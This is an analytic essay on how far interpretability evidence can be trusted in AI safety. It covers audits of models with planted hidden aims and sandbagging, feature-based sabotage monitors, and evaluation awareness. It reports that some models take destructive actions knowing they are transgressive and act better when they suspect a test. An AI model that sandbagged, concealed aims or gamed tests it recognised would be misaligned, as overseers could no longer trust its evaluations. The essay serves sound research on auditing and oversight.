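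*AuditBench*, which Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues released in 2026, makes such measurements easier. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator tried to uncover the behaviours with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside. Some tools that performed well when researchers tested them alone did not help the investigator. PCAST's distinction applies here, since a tool can be sound and still fail to help the person or program using it.

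All 56 models have a hidden aim planted in them. PCAST criticised firearms studies for a similar design, in which the gun that fired the bullet was always among the options. An examiner could get a perfect score by always choosing the closest match, but would then accuse an innocent person whenever the real gun was missing. An auditor who knows that every model has a hidden aim can likewise report whatever looks most suspicious without risk of accusing a clean model. Measuring false alarms requires including some models with nothing planted in them and not telling auditors how many there are.

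*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues, describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which. The second team could not do so reliably. Questioning the models from outside failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined activity inside the models seemed more promising, though the first team had not tried as hard to defeat them. Further training usually brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, which made them look as if they had deliberately done badly too. Five models were too few to show how often such false alarms happen.

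AI auditors create a further difficulty for test designers because they may remember published answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their published functions from memory, although it had not mentioned recognising the task while working on it. Haklay and colleagues then scrambled the experimental results shown to the agent. Its accuracy dropped substantially once most of each result was noise, so it wasn't relying on memory alone, but lighter scrambling made little difference. PCAST wants organisers to publish their test questions afterwards so that others can judge them. Publication may also spoil the questions for AI auditors, so organisers would need to keep planting new aims.

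### From planted aims to ordinary ones

A blind test on planted aims can show how often a particular team or agent, with particular tools and access, finds aims of a certain kind. If the test includes models without planted aims, it can also show how often that team or agent raises a false alarm. The FBI study measured roughly the same things for fingerprint examiners, and few other kinds of interpretability evidence come as close to measuring expert skill.

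The harder problem is that planted aims may not resemble the ones that worry developers. PCAST requires a study's samples to be like those in real cases, and fingerprint researchers can meet this requirement by collecting smudged prints from known fingers. Interpretability researchers don't have a collection of hidden aims that arose in ordinary training, so they can't check how closely planted aims resemble them.

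The way researchers plant a behaviour appears to affect how easily auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, auditors had more success with models that had learned a behaviour from made-up documents than with models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. Ordinary training is unlikely to include a document explaining the aim it produces. That aim might also be vaguer than anything researchers would plant, perhaps a cluster of tendencies that only sometimes work together, and auditors could then disagree about whether they had found it. High success rates on document-trained models therefore probably overstate how well auditors would do on ordinarily trained ones.

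An aim that arises by accident could occasionally be easier to find than a planted one. Researchers often train their test models to keep the planted aim secret, whereas a model with an accidental aim may not have been trained to hide it. An auditor's failure to find a well-hidden planted aim therefore doesn't prove that the auditor would miss an accidental one that isn't hidden.

Researchers could narrow the gap by planting the same aim in several ways and seeing how much the success rate changes. If it hardly changed, they would have better grounds for expecting it to hold for an aim that nobody planted. They could also use ordinary models whose faults were discovered later. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had unintentionally made the model excessively flattering. An auditor unaware of the episode could examine the versions from before and after the update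 without being told which was which. Such cases would better represent what ordinary training produces, although they would include only faults that somebody noticed.

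## Convergence of independent methods

Blind tests work because someone planted the answer. An ordinary new model has no planted answer, so a developer may examine it with several methods and see whether the results match. A match counts as convergence only if the methods are likely to fail in different ways. If a hundred researchers share one instrument, their agreement is not convergence, because a single fault in the instrument could mislead them all.

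### Microscopes and thermometers

Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes* gives the classic example. Electron microscopes show small dark dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. The dots might be part of the platelet or a product of the instrument. To find out which, biologists fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with an electron microscope. They photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which uses light given off by a stain. The dots appeared in the same places. The two instruments rely on almost unrelated physics, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both had produced the same false pattern. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots weren't real, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the photographs.

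The matching photographs show that something is there, but not what it is or does. Hacking left those questions to biochemists. Similarly, if two methods both pick out head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, their agreement is a reason to think the head affects the output, but not to call it a "Negative Name Mover". Hacking also admitted that such matches are not conclusive.

His second argument concerns the grid itself. Manufacturers draw it large, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. People who look at the grid through a dozen kinds of microscope see the same letters each time, and they know those letters should be there because the manufacturers drew them.

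In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways. If an argument has ten steps, each 90% reliable, and one bad step ruins it, it holds only about 35% of the time. Three separate arguments for the same result, each 90% reliable, all fail only once in a thousand times, provided they fail independently. Wimsatt calls results "pseudo-robust" when they seem robust only because the methods share a weakness.

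Early users of thermometers had no independent standard to check them against. To show that mercury expands evenly with temperature, they had to know the temperature already. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the French physicist Victor Regnault approached this problem in the 1840s. Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures hardly disagreed at all, so he preferred air thermometers. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove that one was accurate, since all thermometers of that type might agree on the wrong temperature.

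Comparing different types of thermometer helped more. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and put the melting point of silver at 4,717°F. Later experimenters used the expansion of platinum and of air, and got figures near 1,850°F. Neither method was an accepted standard at such temperatures, but their results agreed with each other and not with Wedgwood's. The modern figure is 1,763°F. Chang calls it "epistemic iteration" when people start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the first with it.

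### How much a second method adds

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, ask what "independent" has to mean for such arguments to work. Philosophers usually mean that the methods rely on different materials or theories, as Hacking's microscopes did. Stegenga and Menon argue that this is not enough. Once we know whether the hypothesis H is true, one result must give us no further information about the other. In that case we can multiply their likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each result E supports H:

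LR(E) = Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | not H)

LR(E₁ and E₂) = LR(E₁) × LR(E₂)

Suppose one model in twenty has a mechanism for deception. Each of two methods gives a positive result for 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. One positive result raises the probability of a deception mechanism from 5% to about 30%. Two independent positive results have a combined ratio of 64 and raise the probability to 77%.

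Now suppose both methods share a flaw that makes them raise a false alarm together in 5% of clean models, while each method's overall error rates stay the same. The combined ratio falls from 64 to about 12, and the probability falls to 39%. The flaw is rare, but it causes nearly all the cases in which both methods wrongly flag a clean model. Similarly, if both methods tend to miss the same problems, two clean reports are weaker evidence that a model is clean.

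Findings from methods that have nothing in common can even count against a hypothesis that each finding supports alone. One method might find a circuit for refusals in a model's early layers, and another might find one in the late layers. Each finding alone may raise the probability that the model has exactly one such circuit, but together they suggest that it has more than one.

### N-rays and mesosomes

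In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. He detected it by a slight brightening of a small spark, and later of a phosphorescent screen and a dim gas flame. Other French scientists saw the effect too, and some reported N-rays coming from human nerves and muscles.

The apparent agreement among Blondlot's several detectors and observers depended in every case on a person in a dark room judging whether a faint glow had become brighter, and that person usually knew when it should. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904. In one experiment, an aluminium prism spread the rays out and an observer read off their positions. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on reporting the same positions. Wood objected that Blondlot's photographs of the spark also depended on the experimenter,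 who timed the exposures by hand and knew which ones were supposed to come out brighter.

Bacteriologists made a subtler mistake with mesosomes, structures they saw inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. As Stegenga and Menon recount, the biologist Philip Fitz-James preserved bacteria in several ways, examined them with both electron and light microscopes, and reported using a special stain to see mesosomes in living cells. Other researchers found mesosomes in more species, and biochemists purified them and tried to work out their function. Most scientists eventually concluded that preparing the specimens had created the structures, partly because mesosomes didn't appear in bacteria preserved in new ways.

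The microscopes used different physics, as Hacking's did, but this doesn't protect against damage to a specimen before it reaches either one. Stegenga and Menon also cite the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who found that supporters of mesosomes counted results that agreed as evidence and blamed conflicting results on differences in experimental set-up. A developer who reports that three methods agree should therefore also report any other methods it tried.

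### Whether calibration breaks the circle

Such faults are hard to find without knowing the right answer. This is the same problem as Collins's circle of detectors and results, which philosophers call the experimenter's regress. The dispute he studied began in 1969, when Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups found none. They calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy, which their data analysis picked up better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises Collins's conclusion that calibration alone can't validate the results.

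Franklin replied that the physicists had good reasons for siding against Weber. Critics also ran Weber's own analysis on their data and still found nothing. Weber had reported matching signals from his detector and another laboratory's, but he had confused their time zones and was comparing records made more than four hours apart. Franklin adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that the episode was unusual, because in most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate. According to the encyclopedia, Collins answered that what counts as reasonable is itself a social matter.

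Franklin's argument about Weber is more convincing than Collins's, because the critics' checks did not all depend on the shape of the pulses. But Collins was right that calibration works only to the extent that the substitute resembles what researchers are looking for. This is barely a problem for predictions about what happens when researchers switch off an attention head. It is a larger problem for a claim to have found every mechanism for deception, as it was for the search for gravitational waves in 1969, because aims that researchers plant in a model are only substitutes for those that arise naturally.

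### What interpretability methods assume

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the assumptions researchers need to draw causal conclusions from probes and other methods. A probe is a classifier that reads some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activity. Researchers who use one assume that the property occupies a small part of the activity and that removing this part removes the property completely. With a sparse autoencoder, they assume that its features are the model's own units, that each stands for one thing, and that no important features are missing. With activation patching, they assume that swapping activations doesn't open a route the model normally leaves unused, that no other route matters, and that the output score captures the behaviour.

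Behavioural tests only compare inputs with outputs, so they avoid all these assumptions about a model's insides. But researchers still have to assume that the model behaves in use as it does in the test. Méloux and colleagues also point out that such tests cannot single out one mechanism.

Some pairs of methods share more than others:

| Methods that agree | What they share | What their agreement adds |
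|---|---|---|
| Probe and sparse autoencoder | Usually, the assumption that a concept is a straight direction in the activity | Little about whether the model uses the concept, since neither changes anything |
| Sparse autoencoder and patching of its features | The autoencoder's way of dividing up the activity | Evidence that the features have an effect, but not that they are the right units |
| Probe and patching along the probe's direction | The chosen direction | Less than it seems, since the patch may open an unused route |
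| Patching and behavioural tests | Often the same prompts and output score | Little about how the model behaves elsewhere |
| Probe and behavioural tests | The labels, if researchers take them from the model's answers | Little if they do, more if the labels have another source |
| Sparse autoencoder and behavioural tests | Often only the prompts and the concept | Usually the most, provided both address the same claim |

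The third pair can agree completely and still be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that a patch can reproduce an output through disconnected and dormant components. The survey illustrates this with the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

Suppose three numbers describe a model's activity. The first changes with the concept but has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in normal use, but changing it would change the answer. The third carries the signal the model uses. One input gives (0, 0, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 1). A probe along the direction v = (1, 1, 0) separates these inputs perfectly. Patching the second input's value along v into the first input's activity adds (½, ½, 0). This changes the answer because the second number is no longer 0. The patch therefore seems to confirm the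 probe, even though it leaves the third number unchanged.

Researchers can detect this by checking whether the direction has any effect in the unmodified model, but they often don't state the assumption that would prompt the check. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is. Still, a regulator reading those papers would have found no such section to help identify which methods were likely to fail together.

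### One convergence and one conflict

The finding that GPT-2 Small's three main Name Mover heads copy names is a good example of convergence, because both patching and a later analysis of the weights alone support it. A badly chosen sentence template could have misled the patching study but not the weight analysis.

A more recent result gives useful but less independent support, because its searches covered only four heads that Wang's group had already chosen. Wang's group had found that these heads steer the network away from the repeated name, apparently by using both its identity and its position. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, reproduced the finding on their own sentences and then used several search methods to look for the two signals. When they treated each head as a unit, position fitted best with heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and identity with head 8.10. Searching for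 directions within the heads gave an even better fit.

Two methods gave mostly different results in a study of a truth probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Google's Gemma 2 9B model to answer factual questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to divide its activity into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and again by how much a small change in it should affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top hundred on both lists. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features the probe relied on were not among those that the model's answer was most sensitive to.

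The researchers then removed features and measured how many answers changed. Removing features near the top of both lists changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number from the probe's list alone changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was smaller on statements the researchers had held back, at 12% against 8.5%. So the probe was detecting real information, but a developer who used its weights to identify what drives false answers would mostly have picked the wrong features.

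The features on both lists are not specific to lying. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without making the model more accurate. The agreement between the second ranking and the removals is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measured effects on the same choice, at the same layer, through the same autoencoder.

### Networks with known circuits

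Interpretability researchers can make their own version of Hacking's grid by building a network whose circuit they know. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program directly into a network's weights. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 such programs. Some methods do very well on these networks. One, described in *Circuit Compositions* (2024), recovered every neuron in three of the four networks it was tested on.

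But according to *InterpBench* (2024), unlike ordinary trained networks, Tracr networks have mostly zero weights and activations and never pack several features into the same neurons. InterpBench therefore trains its networks to follow a program. During training, researchers replace some of a network's activations on one input with those from another, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's after the corresponding swap. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network.

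Mueller and colleagues used this approach in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025. They built one network with a known circuit for completing names and used each method to rank the network's connections by importance. The score is the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. They also tested the methods on ordinary models such as GPT-2 Small. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so they measured how far the performance of circuits of various sizes departed from that of the whole model. The best score on this measure is 0.

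| How the method ranks connections | Built network (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effect of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| A more careful estimate | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activity without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Only the middle column, for the built network, has a known correct answer, and its results are very different from the others. Patching every connection did best on GPT-2 Small but worst on the built network, where it did worse than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since patching is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they work together. With only one built network, it is hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

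The benchmark's other half tests whether methods can find a particular step of an algorithm inside ordinary models, again without known correct answers to check against. Methods did well at finding where a model stores the answer to a multiple-choice question but badly at finding the "carry the one" step in addition, which the researchers acknowledge the models may not have. This is another case of Collins's regress, because a low score may mean either that the method is bad or that there was nothing to find.

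High scores are ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later contest on the same benchmark, methods that used non-linear recodings improved substantially on this half. The improvement may be real progress, or it may come from the flexibility of the recodings, since Sutter and colleagues had shown that elaborate enough recodings can match an algorithm to a network that can't do the task.

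Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits to test whether the usual score was higher for the one that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits that four search methods had found in ordinary language models, the worse one scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs. In some purpose-built networks, an altered circuit scored higher than the true one. Calculating the score involves replacing activity outside the circuit, so the remaining parts receive unfamiliar inputs, and a circuit may score well because it handles those inputs well. When the researchers restored some of the original activity in 100 persistent cases they had selected, the ranking reversed in 96.

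Their own standard is imperfect because it also replaces activity outside the circuit, and many of the differences were small when the replacements came from other prompts. Even so, a method's excellent score on GPT-2 Small is weaker evidence than it appears.

Researchers have built similar tests for sparse autoencoders by generating artificial activity from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that packed 3,200 features into 100 numbers. Three popular designs accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the activity but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well without finding the right units, although packing features so tightly may have made the test unusually hard.

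### Whether built networks resemble trained ones

Weber's objection to the calibration pulses applies to all these tests. A method could find every circuit that researchers build and still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

The networks that researchers manage to build are also a biased sample. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 programs to InterpBench. Of the trained networks, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and had to be left out, and one program took too long to compile. The remaining eight were presumably among the easier ones to build. The training method also matters, as it does with planted aims. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the method strongly affects how interpretable a test network is.

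Researchers can check an artificial test by seeing whether it reproduces failures already known from real models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activity from 16,384 features, some of which were related or tended to occur together. Autoencoders trained on this activity had several of these known faults, including reconstructing the activity well while learning poor features. This makes the test more believable for those faults, but gives little reason to trust it about faults that nobody has yet noticed in a real model.

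The disagreement over patching shows why the resemblance matters. Patching may be the best method for GPT-2 Small, with the built network misleading us, or the built network may be a fair test and the score on GPT-2 Small misleading. Geng and colleagues give some reason to suspect the score, but one built network isn't enough to tell which is right. Researchers could train many networks to follow the same program in different ways, much as Regnault varied the glass to see whether the readings changed. If a method ranked the true circuit highly in only some of them, a developer would have little reason to trust it on a model that nobody built to a plan.

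## What developers and regulators ask of interpretability evidence now

Developers have to decide whether to release models whose inner workings nobody designed, and they must do so before researchers agree on which interpretability methods work. They have begun to cite interpretability. In 2024 an Anthropic researcher imagined a safety case that relied almost entirely on it, but it plays a much smaller part in the reports Anthropic now publishes.

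### A safety case built on features

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) describes three ways to argue that a very capable model won't sabotage the people overseeing it. ASL-4 is Anthropic's label for models that could, for example, copy themselves without human help or cause catastrophic harm if misused. The sketches are hypothetical and do not commit Anthropic to anything.

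The first sketch claims that the model could not sabotage its developer or undermine oversight without setting off a monitor that watches its features. To support this claim, a developer would:

1. Use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. Watch these features while people use the model, and go back to a weaker model if they become active more than a handful of times.
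3. Strengthen or weaken features related to being in a test, and see whether the model behaves differently.
4. Have one team build models with hidden aims while another team tries to catch them.

This works only if the autoencoder has learned the dangerous features, every attempt at sabotage activates them, and the model can't control its own activity well enough to suppress them. The sketch assumes the third condition but notes that a real safety case would have to justify it.

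The second condition is probably the hardest to support. If researchers switched off a feature in a test model and the model stopped attempting sabotage, that would show that this model needed the feature. But another model might plan sabotage in a different way, much as GPT-2 Small has backup heads for completing names.

The researcher Goldowsky-Dill raised a problem with the first condition. A feature of high concern must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model. But an autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data. The developer therefore has to find the feature elsewhere, such as in transcripts of harmful behaviour or in a version of the model without safety training, and hope that it carries over.

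A reply defending the sketch agreed that finding such features was an open problem. It suggested sounding the alarm only when "harmful intent" was active and "these are a fictional character's thoughts" was not. This would avoid many false alarms about stories, but if the second feature were mislabelled, the alarm might not sound for a real plan.

Grosse also acknowledged that features may not separate harmless contexts from harmful ones and that planted aims may not be realistic. Grosse thought that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds" in dealing with sabotage. The interpretability sketch assumes objectivity in the most demanding sense, since it works only if there is a fact about which features carry harmful intent and researchers find it. The rule for withdrawing the model is mechanical only after someone has chosen the features.

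### What Anthropic's reports rest on

Anthropic changed its approach when it wrote about a real model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. They had planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't do serious damage, that it didn't intend to, and that people would stop it if it tried. Interpretability would have supported the argument about intent.

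Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains why this plan failed. Without monitoring, current models can already do alarming things. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no lasting hidden malice, but could not rule out rare situations that would make a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the monitoring it would need. The team instead listed nine routes to catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims about them. They called the result a risk report because other industries expect more rigour from a "safety case" than AI developers can yet offer.

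Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, defends eight claims about misalignment. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support it:

| Argument | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to cause misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
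| The training these models actually received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reading of the report, describes the four arguments as converging on the third claim. Their combined conclusion is stronger than any single argument's, which is reasonable only if the arguments are likely to fail for different reasons. The first and last probably share a weakness, because an audit that misses a hidden aim in this year's model may have missed it in last year's.

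The report uses interpretability mainly in its alignment assessment, alongside many behavioural tests, so its overall conclusion could hold without the interpretability evidence. The conclusion depends more on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If that claim is wrong, failing to find hidden aims is much weaker evidence that the models have none. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that this claim is wrong and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

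Anthropic later examined its models' misbehaviour in cybersecurity incidents and admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after the disclosure of such incidents. The estimate therefore changed because of how models had behaved, not because of anything researchers had found inside them. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low" and referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

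### Two findings from inside the models

Interpretability has been better at revealing problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Evidence from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggests what such analyses may find. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's system card, researchers regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them.

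Researchers can measure these representations, but "aware" is their interpretation. A feature that responds to broken rules might be active because the model represents a file as off limits, whether or not this affects its decision. Still, a company trying to slant its report would have little reason to invent this finding, and the safety conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The second finding concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), describes how the company measured whether its models recognise tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated test, and a language model judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. Scores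 from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the model noticed the test but did not act differently because of it. A score of 6 or more means that readings from inside the model connect this recognition to a specific choice.

Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% excludes transcripts in which the model recognised the test but the judge saw no effect on its choices. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the other safety results are too favourable, or by how much.

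The score also implies a causal claim based on a reading. A judge may find it plausible that a suspicion of being tested influenced a decision, but a reading shows only an association on the causal ladder of Joshi and colleagues.

This audit is objective mainly in the procedural sense that Anthropic can apply the same instructions and cut-off to every transcript. Outsiders have had no comparable way to repeat it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before release through an API, which lets a user send prompts and receive answers. That access would not have been enough to check the audit, though METR was not trying to do so. It was assessing whether the model could automate AI research (METR, 2026). METR drafted its own summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

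The August risk report also includes a review by Claude, which may well share the blind spots of the models it is helping to assess.

### Why behavioural tests are losing weight

AI evaluators increasingly have trouble learning how models usually behave, because models may act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in writing during tests that they were being tested.

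Apollo, which specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, had worked with OpenAI to study how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model as it worked. Removing its suspicions of being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such suspicions lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the suspicions themselves, this is better evidence that suspicion affects behaviour than a comparison between suspicious and unsuspicious runs.

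But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found written signs of test recognition 0.8% of the time and unwritten signs 6.5% of the time. It found the unwritten signs using probes and an "activation verbalizer", which turns internal activity into words. A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, detected signs of recognition 16% of the time in cases where the model never mentioned a test. These rates and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests and tools, so they can't be compared directly. They do indicate that a model's written reasoning can leave out a good deal.

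In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This suggests that the models had behaved better because they recognised the tests. Such experiments need a comparison with equally large changes to unrelated activity, though, because any large disturbance might make a model behave worse.

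Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume a model always recognizes when it is being tested, and that this recognition affects every result they get without access to the model's internals. That is a sensible precaution when they are looking for deception, but the o3 experiment gives less reason to distrust, for example, a test of whether a model can translate French. Apollo also tests models for developers and would benefit from the access it recommends. It argues that internal activity is harder to disguise through training than written output, but evaluators still have to identify the right activity.

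The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a wider decline. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews and other evidence in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Most of these researchers, joined by others, then tracked the relevant properties in tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties were weakening by December, some faster than expected.

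Developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. If that reasoning becomes less informative, the monitored agent's internal activity is one of the few other sources of evidence. That would make accurate interpretability evidence more valuable without making the evidence any more likely to be accurate.

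### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable models) to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Under the Act's timetable, this duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce it from August 2026. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

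The Code's safety chapter requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means an evaluation should be sound in its own setting, be informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere, and give consistent results when repeated. Reproducibility is procedural objectivity, and it is the easiest of the three for an interpretability team to provide. A team could publish its code, settings and random seed, but as Mahale's study of GPT-2 Small showed, that would not establish that it had found the right circuit.

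Apollo points to two further provisions. Developers should elicit a model's abilities in ways that minimise the risk of it deceiving its evaluators, and leave safety margins for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A developer whose model recognises tests may find it hard to satisfy these provisions with behavioural evidence alone, although neither mentions features or circuits.

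According to Apollo, the Code lists a model's activations among the things a developer's own evaluators should have access to, where appropriate. This access rule doesn't require anyone to produce a mechanistic explanation. The Code also calls for developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for such evaluators and found none. Applying this requirement takes some trained judgment, because somebody has to decide who is qualified.

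California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. So developers need not report a deceptive plan that researchers see only in a model's activations during such a test. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law sets a standard for when evidence about a model's internals counts as objective.

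The UK has chosen to work through technical standards. In October 2026, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would help develop best practice but was not seeking to impose requirements. A community of developers and government researchers would thus settle by discussion what counts as good evidence, which is closest to Longino's idea of objectivity.

### Three levels of outside access

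The European Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. It describes three standards that a developer might use: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed an access level for each in January:

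| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question several versions of the model, read its reasoning and turn off its filters | The model's standing instructions, the general contents of its training data and brief statements about internal tests | Best practice |
| 2 | Also train the model further and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Also the methods of internal tests in detail | State of the art |
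| 3 | Also read and change its activations | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More innovative |

Evaluators would have at least 20 business days at the first two levels of access and longer at the third. Only the third would allow activation patching. Charnock and colleagues describe observing some activations as an intermediate form of access in their general discussion, but they don't list it under level 2. An evaluator with level 2 access could therefore study a developer's methods in detail but couldn't check any features.

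In practice, evaluators have often not had even level 1 access. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it 10 business days of API access with visible reasoning, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to take OpenAI's word for this.

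Charnock's group classified access to activations as beyond the state of the art because outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed model. Apollo wants European guidelines to treat it as the state of the art, since developers already use it internally. Apollo has the better argument. If the standard depends on what access companies have given outsiders in the past, they can keep it low by giving outsiders very little. The Code's definition also refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology, which presumably includes research inside the companies.

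Developers have reason to be cautious, because outsiders with deep access might reconstruct secret details of a model's design or leak ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by letting evaluators run their experiments on the company's servers, so the weights never leave.

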